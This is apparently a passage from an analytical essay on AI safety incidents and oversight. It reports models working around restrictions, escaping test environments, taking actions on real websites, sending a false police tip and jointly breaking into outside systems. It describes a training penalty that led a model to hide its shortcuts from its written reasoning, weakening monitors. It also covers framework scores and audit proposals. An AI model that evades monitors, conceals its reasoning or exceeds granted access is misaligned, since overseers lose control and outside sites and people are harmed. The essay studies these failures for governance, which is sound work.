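To test whether the models had simply believed their instructions, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model, Claude Mythos 5, was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and attacked anyway. Anthropic therefore considers the behaviour misaligned, though narrow in scope. The models kept to the exercise they had been given, never concealed their actions and sometimes tried to stop. One edited transcript can't show how often a model would behave this way.

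Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic filter that the company built afterwards. When a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the filter blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also reviewed recent tests and found more faulty set-ups that models had used, but none had led to a breach of an outside system.

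On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers a wider range of incidents. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where it ended up as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

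The false tip shows a limitation of safety frameworks, which mostly sort models by dangerous capabilities. Almost any model with internet access can fill in a form on a police website, including small models that reasonably get few tests for bioweapons.

### Google's misplaced penalty

Google reported a failure that involved no outside system. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on 13 October, describes a training run that penalized the model for taking shortcuts. By accident, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

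The penalty changed the model's reasoning more than its behaviour, so anyone who judged this run by the shortcuts in the reasoning would have thought that the penalty worked. The reasoning was a surrogate measure, like the irregular heartbeats that the heart drugs suppressed without saving lives. The side effect could also weaken other controls, such as OpenAI's monitors, which depend on models writing down what they are doing.

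Google gave the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Engineers could have prevented the fault by checking before the run which text the penalty would apply to. Such a check is a good candidate for a fixed rule because the hazard is known, the check takes little work and an auditor could confirm that engineers had done it.

### Which failures a standard procedure would have prevented

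| Case | Type of failure | Check that might have helped | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Known and uncontrolled | A test for sycophancy | Sycophancy tests before launch |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Known but procedure not applied; agents' cooperation partly novel | Monitoring of internal tests | Compulsory monitoring, stricter isolation |
| OpenAI's September breach | Known and uncontrolled, because the controls had gaps | Trials of the restrictions and the shutdown | Offline training, faster shutdown |
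| Anthropic's partner-built tests | Known but procedure not applied | Checking the connection before each test | Automatic blocking and alerts |
| Claude's actions on real websites | Known and uncontrolled | Limits on internet access | No live internet access in internal evaluations |
| Google's penalty | Known but procedure not applied | Checking what the penalty reads | No specific new check disclosed |

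None of the six cases was wholly novel. But as with the disasters in other industries, it is easier to call a hazard known after it has caused trouble, and "AI agents may get around restrictions" is broad enough to cover almost anything an agent does. With a narrower description, more of the attack on Hugging Face would count as novel.

A standard procedure would most clearly have prevented Google's fault and the incidents in Anthropic's partner-built tests, because each needed somebody to confirm that the set-up matched the plan. A sycophancy test would probably have stopped the GPT-4o update too, if OpenAI had let the result block the launch. Monitoring might have ended the attack on Hugging Face early, but it wouldn't have kept the agents from attempting it. OpenAI's September breach is the hardest case for supporters of procedures, because the company had just strengthened its controls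 against the same hazard.

Several of these checks, including sycophancy tests, monitoring of all high-capability tests and offline training, became standard at the company concerned only after the failure. A regulator who had turned the industry's common practice into law in early 2025 would probably have required none of them. The routine-only hypothesis predicts that checks will follow failures in this way, although the failures so far have been small enough to learn from.

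How much we can learn about tail risk from these failures depends on whether they share causes with a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face probably does, because the agents cheated, acquired access that nobody had given them and worked together, and a future loss of control could well start the same way. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". The sycophantic update is a weaker proxy for a loss of control, but it shows how a single fault can affect a very large number of people at once.

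### What developers disclose

Developers mostly chose which of these failures to report and when, so the cases are not a random sample of AI failures. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security alert and five days before OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported more cases in September, along with a new process for staff to report safety issues internally. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), the company had acknowledged dozens of further incidents by the end of that month, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia.

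OpenAI took weeks to disclose that its agents had also taken over a German wiki forum. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* quotes the company as saying that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting misalignment. State and EU incident-reporting rules cover serious harm, so they may not cover many of the smaller failures that could serve as early warnings.

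Incident counts are therefore a poor way to compare developers. A company that searches 481 million transcripts will find more incidents than one that doesn't look, just as device makers reported more recalls after inspectors cited them for poor reporting. Most of the evidence here comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. This could mean they have more failures than other developers, or only that they publish more about their failures.

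Developers also have a reason to describe their failures as fixable. There is some independent confirmation for the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research had three people on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. In a statement reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they wrote that, apart from the redactions they noted in the text, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But they looked mostly at one week in July and not at the earlier warnings.

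### Scores for safety frameworks

Outsiders can assess published safety frameworks more easily than they can count failures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

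An imaginary company that adopted the best practice found among the 12 on every criterion would score 54% overall (the "peer ceiling"), three times the median.

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is largest for governance, where companies could copy a lot from each other and from older industries. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, while Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. A common standard could considerably improve governance at the weakest developers.

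A common standard would do less to prevent novel failures. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and their frameworks concentrate on set categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. For loss of control, companies typically described open research directions instead of specific safeguards. If companies copied each other's current practices, much of this gap would remain.

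All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many commitments use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", even for major steps such as pausing development. Several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments. California law may also encourage vagueness, because the state can fine a developer for violating its own framework, and a vague commitment is harder to violate.

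Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. They explain that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a lower standard. Such logs would also help distinguish learning from the normalization of deviance.

These scores measure a written process. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that companies may not do what their documents describe. Scoring also required some subjective judgement. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper whose lead author also worked on the assessment, so people with a different idea of good risk management might rank the companies differently. The scores date from late 2025, and frameworks change quickly. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports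 that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting a safety document that mostly dated from 2023, when many of its concerns were still theoretical.

No study yet links higher scores to fewer serious failures. Researchers couldn't do a useful study with only 12 companies and no catastrophes. Counts of ordinary incidents would be misleading if developers with better frameworks also search harder for incidents and disclose more of them. Anthropic had the highest score and has disclosed several incidents, which is weak evidence about whether its framework works. The scores are more useful for showing which commitments are missing.

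### The proposal for outside audits

An auditor with access to a company could find out whether it keeps its commitments, which a framework score can't show. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards.

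The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors might read governance records, look inside models, check how the company uses computing power, and interview staff.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels:

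- **Level 1** is the peak of current practice. They recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers.
- **Level 2** requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's own statements and a fuller look at risks across the company. They want the most advanced developers to reach it soon.
- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out the possibility that the company was deceiving it about anything significant.

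Auditors who examined only OpenAI's public products would have missed the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the main model was internal and the public version of ChatGPT had better safeguards. Auditors who examined the whole organisation could have discovered that the monitors didn't cover internal cybersecurity tests. An auditor who compared Anthropic's test plans with the actual set-up could have found the live internet connection. At both companies, people believed a control applied where it didn't, and an outsider without a deadline for the next model may be more likely to check.

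Audits are less effective when conditions change quickly. The agents broke into Hugging Face less than a week after contact resumed, so an annual inspection would help little once an attack had begun. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire when their assumptions stop being true. OpenAI's September breach, for example, would have invalidated any finding that depended on its models having no internet access. Their proposal also combines periodic reviews with continuous automated monitoring and extra reviews after major changes or incidents.

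The proposal is also meant to keep audits from becoming a formality. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones a developer had selected, and could change the scope of an audit when they found something unexpected. This would make them less likely to share the developer's blind spots. But the proposal's standardized process and accreditation scheme could lead auditors to all look for the same things.

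To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor and make people wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. They also want to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine, and they propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. The FDA inspection results suggest rotating auditors regularly as well.

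Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and might gain business if audits were required. OpenAI, which would itself be audited, supports their proposal and has called for governments to support independent assessments. Neither fact shows that audits would make catastrophes rarer, and the certification of Responsible Care members shows that adding auditors doesn't always measurably reduce accidents.

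How much an audit finds depends heavily on whom the auditors talk to. In June 2026, the OpenAI leaders who later handled the outage could have described the security procedures accurately and still left out the most important fact, which was what the agents were doing, because only another team had seen it.
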